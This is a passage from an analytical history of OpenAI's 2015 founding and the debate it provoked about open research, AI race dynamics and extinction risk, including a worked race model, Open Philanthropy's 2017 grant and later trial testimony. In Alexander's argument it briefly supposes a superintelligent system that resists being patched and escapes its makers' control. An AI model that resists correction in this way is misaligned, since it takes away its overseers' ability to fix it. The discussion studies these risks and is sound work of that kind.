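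The public heard little of this rivalry. In the announcement, Brockman, Sutskever and the team described OpenAI as a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, or how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest when such AI came within reach. The donors included Peter Thiel, who had been DeepMind's first large investor.

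The announcement has no research agenda for alignment and doesn't mention the rule about the board's consent. It describes the founding members as research engineers and scientists. OpenAI would strongly encourage them to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Musk had told Altman three days earlier that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, which may explain why it contains so little about safety.

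The word "safely" was a late addition to OpenAI's launch announcement. On 8 December, Musk and Altman each drafted an opening that unconditionally promised to spread AI as broadly as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), released three days later, said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. The copy on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It is unclear when the company removed "safely" or whether the removal was deliberate.

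Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, responded on the day of the launch in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), where he described OpenAI as the biggest news of the month. He said that he had been talking with Altman and Brockman while they put their team together, and that they had shown a keen interest in making sure AI had a positive impact. He wrote that he looked forward to collaborating with them, was excited to see OpenAI join the field, and was optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research".

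In November 2021 Soares struck out that last sentence and added a note. As far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" about OpenAI, and the sentence misrepresented his overall view because it expressed only the optimism. He also clarified that he had meant OpenAI would mainly do capabilities research and he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too. The original wording could have suggested that he hoped for more of both.

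The note calls for some caution, because Soares was recalling his feelings almost six years later. By then OpenAI had become a leading lab and several of its safety researchers had left. But he didn't claim to have foreseen any of that, and he included the optimism that someone trying to look wise in hindsight would have been tempted to leave out.

FLI reprinted OpenAI's announcement on 11 December without comment. Ten days later it reprinted *Inside OpenAI*, an interview about the new lab in which Fan (2015) wrote that freedom from industry and academia would let OpenAI guide research "along an ethical route". This was friendly publicity for a project whose co-chair had paid for most of FLI's grants programme, but it fell short of an endorsement. Other advocates of safety work in labs had been close to the project for months. By later accounts, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah,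 who studies what happens inside neural networks, attended a dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Musk about starting the organisation. There is better evidence of their views on OpenAI than of FLI's, because all three later took jobs there.

Reactions on LessWrong that December were divided and often hostile. One reader noted that OpenAI planned to do deep-learning research and give away the results, which seemed unlikely to help safe AI more than AI in general, and soon added that the strategy might be counterproductive. Another had been sure that Altman, after months of talking about the dangers of AI, was arranging to fund MIRI, and wondered why he had started his own nonprofit instead. A few readers welcomed the launch because they thought the founders were trying to prevent an arms race, and that this could be worth speeding up AI somewhat in the short run.

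One of the more careful arguments in favour of OpenAI was that it would speed up AI progress only a little. If the field had plenty of money but too few talented people, another billion dollars would mostly move researchers from one employer to another. The founders' emails partly support this. Sutskever told Musk that top people mattered more than large computers, and OpenAI spent its first months trying to hire from Google and Facebook. But Musk also urged the team to look for brilliant people who hadn't finished their degrees, and such hires would have added researchers to the field's leading labs. Higher salaries also draw people in from elsewhere, although that takes years.

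MIRI itself was neutral to friendly. Its January 2016 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute (2016) republished, has a single item on OpenAI. The item mentions Altman, Musk and the $1 billion and lists further reading, but contains no evaluation of the organization.

### What Yudkowsky said from 2021 onwards

Yudkowsky made his best-known remarks about the launch in 2021, in a Twitter thread about how much respect billionaires deserve. He wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance in their lives. In his view, their net effect on the world was their contribution to the harm done by the launch, "plus a rounding error". He included Musk in this, whatever Musk had achieved with rockets and electric cars.

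Some participants in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* assumed that he was at least half joking. Others thought he meant it literally. His conclusion isn't strange given his assumptions. If AGI will probably kill everyone unless people first learn how to align it, and the launch made that harder, then even a small change in the odds of survival outweighs any ordinary achievement. The dispute is over whether the launch made alignment harder to achieve in time.

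Yudkowsky complained that OpenAI had damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people developing AI and those worried about it. One participant doubted that much cooperation would have survived the following six years even without OpenAI. Another said that humanity can barely cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and thought AI would be harder because it costs less to develop, moves faster and offers a larger strategic advantage. A participant who agreed with Yudkowsky replied that OpenAI had made racing more likely, but didn't think OpenAI was uniquely bad. This participant thought it would have been about as harmful if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

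The founding emails suggest that cooperation had begun to falter before December 2015. The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter had brought the two sides together in January, but neither had required anyone to give anything up. By May, Altman wanted someone to beat Google. The others may still have wanted to cooperate, but by June, Musk, one of the conference's most prominent guests, had agreed to back a rival to Google.

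Yudkowsky gave his longest account in 2023 on the podcast Bankless, recorded in *Full Transcript*. When he saw Musk at a conference about the risk of AI disaster, he hoped that powerful people were finally taking notice. He said the result was OpenAI, "which was fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, the founders had misread the problem because they worried that a secret elite would control AI, when nobody knew how to make it safe for anyone to control. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said Musk's answer was to put a summoning circle in every household.

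Eliezer Yudkowsky described his reaction as despair. In his view, humanity had shown in 2015 what it would choose to do, and he cried late at night before going back to work on whatever chances remained. In a follow-up session, recorded in *Transcript*, he called a completely open-source OpenAI "the original suicidal vision" and said that its turn to commerce was an improvement, though far from enough. In a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, quoted by Big Think, he said of the launch: "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this."

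Yudkowsky's accounts agree with one another about his mood, but he gave them all after OpenAI had become famous, and they are less reliable about what happened. He told his interviewers that Musk chose openness because friends were calling him a Luddite. The emails contain nothing to support this and give two other reasons, fear of Google and a belief that spreading AI widely was safer. Yudkowsky also said that OpenAI had a safety department because some of its early funders had asked about ethics, but Altman had called safety a first-class requirement in June 2015, months before the announcement. In the same interview, Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether Christiano had been at OpenAI when Christiano worked on learning from human feedback, and admitted that he hadn't checked the history in much detail.

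His despair is easier to believe than his account of events. Anyone who accepted his 2013 argument about deadlines would have disliked a new lab with a billion-dollar pledge. But his later accounts differ slightly. In 2023 he said that he had kept fighting until he ran out of avenues to pursue and that his hopes had declined over several years, whereas in his remark to Klein he described this as happening in a single day.

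### Why MIRI's opposition was hard to see

A reader relying only on MIRI's public statements in early 2016 would have concluded that it approved of OpenAI. Its director welcomed the new lab, its newsletter reported the launch without criticism, and neither warned about a race. It's unclear what, if anything, Yudkowsky published about the launch in 2015 or 2016, so he may have objected somewhere that few people noticed.

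Part of the explanation may be that Soares and Yudkowsky had no shared opposition to reveal. Soares remembers a mixture of hope and pessimism, while Yudkowsky remembers despair. Both memories can be accurate, and when an organisation's two leading figures disagree about how bad the news is, it will often publish the milder view.

Soares also had something to lose by being blunt, because he was already talking with Altman and Brockman and expected to collaborate with them. If MIRI's best chance of making OpenAI safer was to advise its leaders, attacking them on their first day would have ruined that chance. Some participants in the 2021 debate still thought this way. One worried that criticising Musk in public would make him more stubborn. Another expected public argument to start a culture war without having any effect on OpenAI.

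Yudkowsky gave a different reason on Bankless, saying that by 2023 AI was powerful enough, and the lack of any way to align it obvious enough, that he could say what he had been thinking for some time without people dismissing him out of hand. This suggests he had held back earlier because he expected ridicule. That expectation was reasonable in 2015, when few people outside the field took the risk of human extinction seriously and the new lab had the support of well-known scientists and some of Silicon Valley's most admired businessmen.

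MIRI was also in the middle of its winter fundraiser, which Soares mentioned in the same post. The fundraiser raised $351,411 from 176 people, while OpenAI had announced about 2,800 times as much in funding. Donors give more readily to a cheerful organisation than to one that has just declared a disaster, but nothing in Soares's post suggests that money influenced what he wrote. The launch could also have helped the fundraiser, since one LessWrong reader responded to it by increasing a regular donation to MIRI.

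Some people in the community also seem to have kept quiet on principle. A participant in the 2021 debate described having once behaved as if a "benevolent conspiracy" had worked out which conversations could usefully influence AI politics and which could do harm. On that view, outsiders who disliked OpenAI should say nothing and trust better-informed people to deal with it privately. The participant had since lost faith in the conspiracy and come to think that people needed to argue in public, because no private forum included all the organisations and kept a record of what people had said. An OpenAI employee of more than five years agreed that these discussions should be public, and said the subject had caused them a good deal of anxiety over the years.

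The restraint had a downside, as the LessWrong thread of December 2015 shows. Readers who were uneasy about OpenAI passed on the news that Soares expected to work with it. One of them, who doubted that the founders had thought their plans through, was reassured to hear that MIRI was in touch with them and hoped that the end would be better than the beginning. A researcher considering a job at OpenAI, or a potential donor, could have been reassured by the same post without knowing that its author felt "a bunch of pessimism". If MIRI hoped to discourage people from joining a race, its most trusted people were giving them no reason to stay out.

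The blogger Scott Alexander was less reserved. On 17 December, six days after the launch, he published a long essay against OpenAI's plan to share its research. By early January, someone had sent it to Musk.

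## The argument that open research and a second lab raise the risk

In OpenAI's early years, some critics objected to its promise to share its research, because this could help careless developers build dangerous AI. Others objected to its existence, because a second leading lab gave DeepMind a reason to hurry. OpenAI could address the first objection by publishing less, but not the second.

### Alexander's case against openness

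Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, was mainly about sharing AI research. He was responding to an interview in which Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs would hold back the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people do now. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else would be more dangerous.

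Alexander thought Altman was worrying about the wrong person. Nobody can misuse a superintelligent AI without first being able to control it, and Alexander would have been relieved to hear that anyone could, even Dr. Evil. He worried more about "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but wants to finish first and doesn't think AI could get out of control. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race against "Dr. Good", who keeps testing a system until confident that it is safe. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good's team publishes everything it learns, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person with a copy decides how fast AI advances.

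The argument depends on a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in AI ability. Alexander agreed that if AI improves slowly, there will be many systems of similar ability and time to adjust them, and who controls them will matter a great deal. He expected a jump partly because of how intelligence evolved. On his rough scale of animal intelligence, cows score 90, chimpanzees 99 and modern humans 100, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall within a narrow band. Researchers who could build something as clever as a cow might then need little more than extra computing power to reach human level.

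Alexander's timeline is weak evidence about how fast a machine's intelligence can grow. By his account, it took 20 million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears, and only a few tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. But much of what happened in that last period was people accumulating knowledge while their brains changed little.

His argument also depends on safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI. He pointed out that Google Maps, after years of work by excellent engineers, still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs. Google could patch it, but a system more capable than its makers might resist a patch, and tests on a weak system might not reveal how a much stronger one would behave. If safety took no extra work, Dr. Amoral would gain no head start by skipping it, and a downloaded copy would be as safe as the original.

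If takeoff is slow and control is hard, the argument is less clear than Alexander made it sound. Publishing would still give careless developers dangerous tools, but their early accidents could serve as warnings, and outsiders with access to the code might find faults that its makers missed.

Alexander also asked what OpenAI's founders feared about concentrated power. He argued that if one company dominated AI as Microsoft once dominated personal computing, competitors could catch up. Rich people might get better AI than poor people, but he didn't consider that comparable to human extinction. He expected that a company threatening to become more powerful than the government would be regulated or broken up, unless its AI grew powerful too quickly for officials to react. He thought sharing research was most dangerous in that scenario, called a hard takeoff. Even if Google secretly took over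 the world, he thought Larry Page's rule would be far better than extinction.

The comparison with extinction is persuasive only if openness meaningfully raises the chance of extinction. It also relies on governments being willing to act against a company whose technology they may have come to depend on, and it leaves out the possibility that a government, rather than a company, would monopolise AI.

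Alexander was one of OpenAI's best-known early critics, but he believed the race was already under way when he published the essay, six days after the launch. Near the end, he described his impression, from talking to people in the field, that several teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. He suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who understood the danger and needed a risky strategy to get ahead of careless competitors.

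### The exchange between Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis emailed Musk about OpenAI. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments and asked for Musk's counter-arguments (Internal Tech Emails, *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk*, 2026).

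Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within an hour of Hassabis's email. He accurately summarised the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He didn't dispute either assumption, but wrote that OpenAI should begin to share less as AI came within reach. The "Open" in OpenAI, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

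OpenAI released Sutskever's reply in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and used the exchange to argue that Musk had understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The public didn't learn until 2026 that Hassabis had sent the essay.

Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's main competitor, DeepMind, had personally warned OpenAI's founders that they might be increasing the risk. His motives are hard to read. DeepMind would have benefited if OpenAI attracted fewer researchers, and OpenAI's promise to publish helped attract them. But DeepMind, like everyone else in the field, could also use the discoveries OpenAI gave away. Hassabis also wrote that there were "other important considerations" without saying what they were, so he may have objected to more than openness.

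Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's leaders privately agreed with much of Alexander's conclusion. He had hoped they would have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, and Altman had proposed in November that the board should approve any release that might endanger humanity. People who supported OpenAI because it would share everything had more reason than Alexander to feel misled. But Sutskever's reply covered only when to stop publishing and did not address the danger of competing with DeepMind.

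### Bostrom and Krakovna on what to share

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined the option Sutskever had described, of starting open and closing later. He thanked all three of DeepMind's founders for comments on the paper. He pointed out that a lab can share its source code, scientific ideas, data or safety techniques, and can also be open about its systems' capabilities or its plans for them. These kinds of openness have different effects, so a lab doesn't have to choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

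Bostrom thought that in the near future almost any form of openness would do more good than harm, since it would spread useful technology more cheaply. For the long term, he separated the control problem, his term for alignment, from the political problem of ensuring that whoever controls AI uses it for the common good. Altman and Musk had defended openness mainly as a solution to the political problem, while Alexander had attacked it mainly because of the control problem.

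Bostrom worried mainly that openness would bring competitors closer together. If all labs have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front when someone builds advanced AI. If making a finished system safe takes six months, a lab with a year's lead can stop and do the work, but a lab with a month's lead would fall behind. A lab with a small lead would also fall behind if safety measures made its system run a hundred times more slowly. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

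Bostrom gave less weight to the possibility that openness would speed up AI in general. Faster progress could leave less time for safety work, and safety researchers would gain less than others from a general move to openness because they would probably share most of their work anyway. This concern resembles Yudkowsky's 2013 argument about deadlines, but Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on speed.

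Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. He noted that having many competing humans did little to protect other hominid species. If labs built their systems from the same published code, all those systems might have the same flaw. Openness also might not prevent a small group from taking control. If there were a large overhang of unused potential, such as spare computing power, and only one idea were missing, a small team could add that idea to everyone else's published work and suddenly pull ahead.

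There were also arguments for openness. Developers quickly learn whether a system works but can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe, so outside criticism may help safety work more than other work. Labs that expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race also have less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

This last benefit depends on trust. Bostrom thought a lab might avoid many of the dangers by publishing early and closing later, but a lab that keeps that option can't credibly promise to share advanced AI. Sutskever's plan reduced the danger that Alexander described, but for the same reason it also weakened the protection against monopoly that OpenAI's founders had given as their reason for being open.

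In *Clopen AI* (August 2016), FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna wrote that people in the AI safety community disagreed with each other as well as with outsiders. Many feared that one company would gain the power to create AGI and choose its values, while many others feared what people would do with open-source AGI. She thought complete openness and complete secrecy were both "really bad".

Krakovna drew on Bostrom's distinction between strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and technical information, such as papers and code. She thought papers were safer to share than code, because other researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from a paper alone. She suggested that a lab might publish the part of an AGI's code that specifies its objective but not the part that pursues it, so outsiders could check the objective without being able to run the system. This would work only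 if people could understand the objective by reading it, which is much harder if the system learned its objective from data. She acknowledged that verifying how much a lab was sharing would be difficult, but thought leading companies should agree on guidelines anyway.

### A model of an AI race

Bostrom helped formalise the argument about racing before OpenAI existed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to win. A journal published the paper in 2016. The critics' concern about races therefore can't be a reaction to OpenAI's later success.

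In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking, because skimping on safety can make up for only a small part of the difference in capability between teams.

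Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). Adding teams reduces this level of safety, because a team that is unlikely to win loses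 less by taking risks.

If teams know their own capability but not anyone else's, weaker teams take more risks. If they know every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety level is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

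| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if μ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ *e* |

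The first three columns below show the risks that the formulas give when μ = 2 and *e* = 1. The last column shows the risk for two teams when μ is 1 instead, which puts their capabilities closer together.

| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams | Two teams, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 67% |

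The middle row is the easiest to check. With two teams, the winner's capability averages 1⅓ and its safety is half that, ⅔, which leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster. With five teams, the winner's capability averages 1⅔, but its safety is only a fifth of that, ⅓, so the risk doubles to two in three.

A single team would have nobody to beat and would choose complete safety, so adding a second team raises the risk more than adding any later one, provided that teams know at least their own capability. Critics of OpenAI needed to show this. The last column represents Bostrom's concern about openness. If shared research brings two labs' capabilities closer together, it can raise the risk about as much as adding three labs would.

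Supporters of openness can also use the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity. If openness halves both μ and *e* for the two teams, the risk stays at 0 per cent when teams know nothing and 42 per cent when they know everything, but it rises from 33 to 56 per cent when they know only their own capability. Less enmity also matters with five teams, where the risks fall to 20, 44 and 45 per cent at μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5. But OpenAI's founders cared who won, and Musk in particular thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad.

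Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable anyone is. With more information, weak teams have a reason to gamble and leaders can see when competitors are close. Adding teams can also lower the risk. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, if teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

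### What the model assumes

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first AI decides everything. If takeoff is slow, a lab that finishes second can still affect the outcome, and people can learn from the first lab's mistakes. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If customers want reliable systems, or if engineers can't make a powerful system useful without controlling it, safety work could sometimes help a team win.

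The model may also understate the risk from a single lab. In the model, teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, and any team can be completely safe if it is willing to fall behind. Yudkowsky would deny that anyone knew how to achieve complete safety, whatever they were willing to give up. A single lab could also cause a disaster through overconfidence, even without a competitor pushing it to hurry. Competition would still be harmful in these cases if it reduced the time available, but a second lab might add much less risk than the formulas suggest.

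The model also can't show whether OpenAI added a competitor, because it assumes a fixed number of teams, and the dispute over OpenAI was partly about how many there would have been without it. The teams in the model can't negotiate, although Armstrong and colleagues recommended agreements and mergers as ways out of a race. Their formulas show why competitors might take risks that none of them likes, but the percentages aren't estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI, since nobody had measured μ or *e* for real labs.

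### Hoffman's dilemma and the replies

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that founding OpenAI was a mistake whether or not its research would lead to superintelligence. He first considered the case in which it would. DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, he wrote, but people now saw OpenAI as a close competitor. Each lab might trust itself more than the other and rush to finish first, even if both cared about safety. OpenAI's publications could also help other developers who cared less about safety.

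If OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence, Hoffman thought OpenAI would still do harm, because people who wanted to reduce the risk would fund it, follow it or work there instead of supporting groups such as MIRI that studied the problem directly. He thought this was the more likely case, and cited Open Philanthropy's recent decision to make its largest grant to OpenAI. He accepted that sharing ordinary AI research could make the world richer, but didn't think this was a good reason for someone worried about superintelligence to support OpenAI.

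Hoffman's two cases leave out the beneficial-AI advocates' main hope, that work on capable systems would also teach researchers how to align them. He knew that OpenAI employed people who cared about alignment, including Paul Christiano, a former housemate whom he considered one of the most careful thinkers on the subject. But he didn't see how safety work and capabilities research made sense in the same organisation. To complete the dilemma, he needed to show that what Christiano could learn there would do less good than OpenAI's contribution to the race would do harm, and he didn't try to estimate either.

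He also assumed that more attention to OpenAI meant less attention for groups like MIRI. That was partly true of a funder's time, but a famous lab could also attract people who would never have heard of MIRI.

Some readers replied that other competitors were coming anyway, as Altman had believed when he first proposed the lab. One expected the important race to be between secret projects funded by the American and Chinese governments, in which case closing OpenAI or merging it with DeepMind would make little difference. Another answered that a settlement would still be easier to negotiate with fewer plausible competitors, and that OpenAI might help more groups develop dangerous AI in secret.

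This reply to Hoffman is convincing only if other competitors would have come close to the leaders at about the same time. The leader might have plenty of time for safety work if the next lab appeared five years later, but none if it appeared a month later. In 2017 people could see that governments and large companies were interested in AI, but they couldn't know which would reach the front or when.

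Other readers thought a single dominant lab would itself be dangerous. One argued that OpenAI existed to prevent a company like Google or a nationalistic government from gaining an unbeatable lead and using it to dominate everyone else. This reader agreed that OpenAI wasn't really meant to solve the alignment problem, and doubted that it adequately solved that political problem, because it was still subject to American law. DeepMind's lead would have helped only if its managers and Google chose to use it for safety.

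Hoffman reported that the many people he had talked to in the AI risk community often tried to defend OpenAI, but that none would say they personally thought it had been a good idea as originally conceived. This suggests that private doubts about OpenAI were common by 2017. But he was describing conversations with people he knew, and many people who thought OpenAI was a good idea had gone to work there.

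### Why publishing less doesn't end the race

Another of Hoffman's readers had heard from OpenAI staff that the lab was less open than its name suggested and would share less when that made sense. That account fits Sutskever's email, and a promise to share less would have answered much of Alexander's objection, because a careless developer can't download a system that OpenAI keeps to itself. The reader still thought that OpenAI's public toolkits Gym and Universe had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up AI.

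Secrecy wouldn't have answered Hoffman's objection about competition with DeepMind. In the race model, it may keep labs' capabilities further apart, but it doesn't reduce the number of labs. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams that know only their own capability still run a 33 per cent risk, while a single team runs none. Secrecy can also make labs more suspicious of each other. One of Hoffman's readers wrote that if others seemed to be secretly close to a breakthrough, the natural response would be to develop it in secret too, or to sabotage them. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can hinder the trust labs need to reach agreements.

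A lab can even use openness to keep competitors out. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. He wanted to do so before "Stability or someone else" did (quoted from the trial exhibits in Willison, 2026). He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". If he was right, releasing the model could have reduced the number of competitors, but he was describing a business strategy, not a way to make AI safer.

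Stuart Russell gave pre-trial testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 2 December 2025, a decade after OpenAI's launch. He said that Hassabis had expressed concerns very similar to his own, "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He added that none of the many people he had talked to had contradicted this view.

Russell also testified in court in May 2026. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he described a "winner take all" struggle in which the first company to develop AGI would have a large and growing advantage. This is also the central assumption of the race model. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that Russell told the court that pursuing AGI was in tension with safety.

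OpenAI had tried to exclude Russell's testimony. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and argued that concerns about a race at the expense of safety weren't relevant to the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Musk's side was paying Russell $5,000 an hour, and his role wasn't to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies. His account of what Hassabis told him is also second-hand. Still, it is useful evidence because Hassabis had warned Musk in 2016 that OpenAI's approach might make the world less safe, and by Russell's account, Hassabis now felt unable to leave the race himself.

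There is some evidence that a lab's restraint can benefit its competitors. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for wanting to restrict uses such as mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, rival companies accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. The dispute was over how customers could use AI, not how carefully labs developed it, but it shows why a company might expect others to take its place if it held back.

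Russell's testimony doesn't establish that OpenAI caused the race, or that Hassabis would have felt free to slow down without it. Musk launched another competitor, xAI, in 2023. During the trial, the judge told lawyers that Musk, despite the risks he described, was creating a company "in the exact same space".

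## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant and board seat, 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. Hoffman cited the grant when arguing that OpenAI drew support away from groups like MIRI. Because Karnofsky hoped to make OpenAI safer by helping to govern it, the grant is the clearest test from these years of the beneficial-AI advocates' claim that people can influence a lab from the inside.

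### The terms and the reasoning

OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years and could spend it as it liked. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research wherever there was promising work to do, for careful analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. The published terms include no veto and no right to choose his successor.

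OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. It thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a company or nonprofit trying to build "transformative AI", its term for AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought such organisations would be essential for making safety research respectable and employing safety researchers. Only DeepMind and OpenAI clearly qualified. DeepMind belonged to Google, but Open Philanthropy could make a grant to OpenAI. At a public event in June 2017, recorded by GiveWell (2017), Karnofsky said that his team knew how to fund academics but had no idea how to influence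 industry, "because we can't make a grant to Google Brain", one of Google's AI research groups.

The size of the grant also depended on a forecast. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good prediction for 2017, when OpenAI had no commercial product. But a lab's importance increases both the value of a seat on its board and the value of any delay its critics might have achieved by refusing to help it.

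An audience member at the June event said they had heard "a good amount of concerns" that OpenAI might directly contribute to a bad outcome, and asked Karnofsky about this. Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing". He had explained earlier that evening that Open Philanthropy would accept nine in ten grants failing if the tenth did enough good to make up for them. He said the grant's aim was less to speed OpenAI up than to influence what sort of organisation it became.

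He also rejected the critics' view that safety research was in a race with capabilities research. He expected safety research to become easier as powerful AI came closer, and doubted that ten years of pure safety research beforehand would be worth much. He thought the main value of safety research in 2017 was to build a community of people used to thinking about the problem. In 2013, Yudkowsky had valued early safety research much more highly, because he thought safe AI depended on long sequences of ideas.

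Karnofsky's answer addresses only half of the critics' worry. If the most useful safety research happens late, when systems are powerful enough to study, researchers need that period to last, and competition between leading labs could shorten it.

### Reservations and personal ties

When OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy disagreed with its approach. Open Philanthropy thought distributing AI broadly might reduce the risk, but might also increase it if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. The grant page lists Scott Alexander's essay against openness as one of its three sources. By 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some might arise. It saw the two organisations' different starting assumptions as a reason for the partnership, because the differences would give them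 something to discuss.

The page ends with a disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela married that August, according to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*.

These ties could have biased the decision without anyone acting in bad faith. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which labs mattered, and two of them worked for one of the labs it chose. It is natural to trust housemates and future relatives, and harder to conclude that their employer is making the world more dangerous. But the same ties gave Karnofsky a better view of OpenAI than most donors could have had, and Open Philanthropy disclosed them publicly. Karnofsky said in June that his team had also talked extensively about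 the pros and cons with MIRI and Bostrom's institute, which had no stake in OpenAI, but he didn't report what either had advised.

### What the same funder thought of MIRI

Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI's research the year before, in far more public detail. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Four of them had been written up, and Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, to assess these, with two advisers for each result. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda would make advanced AI safer.

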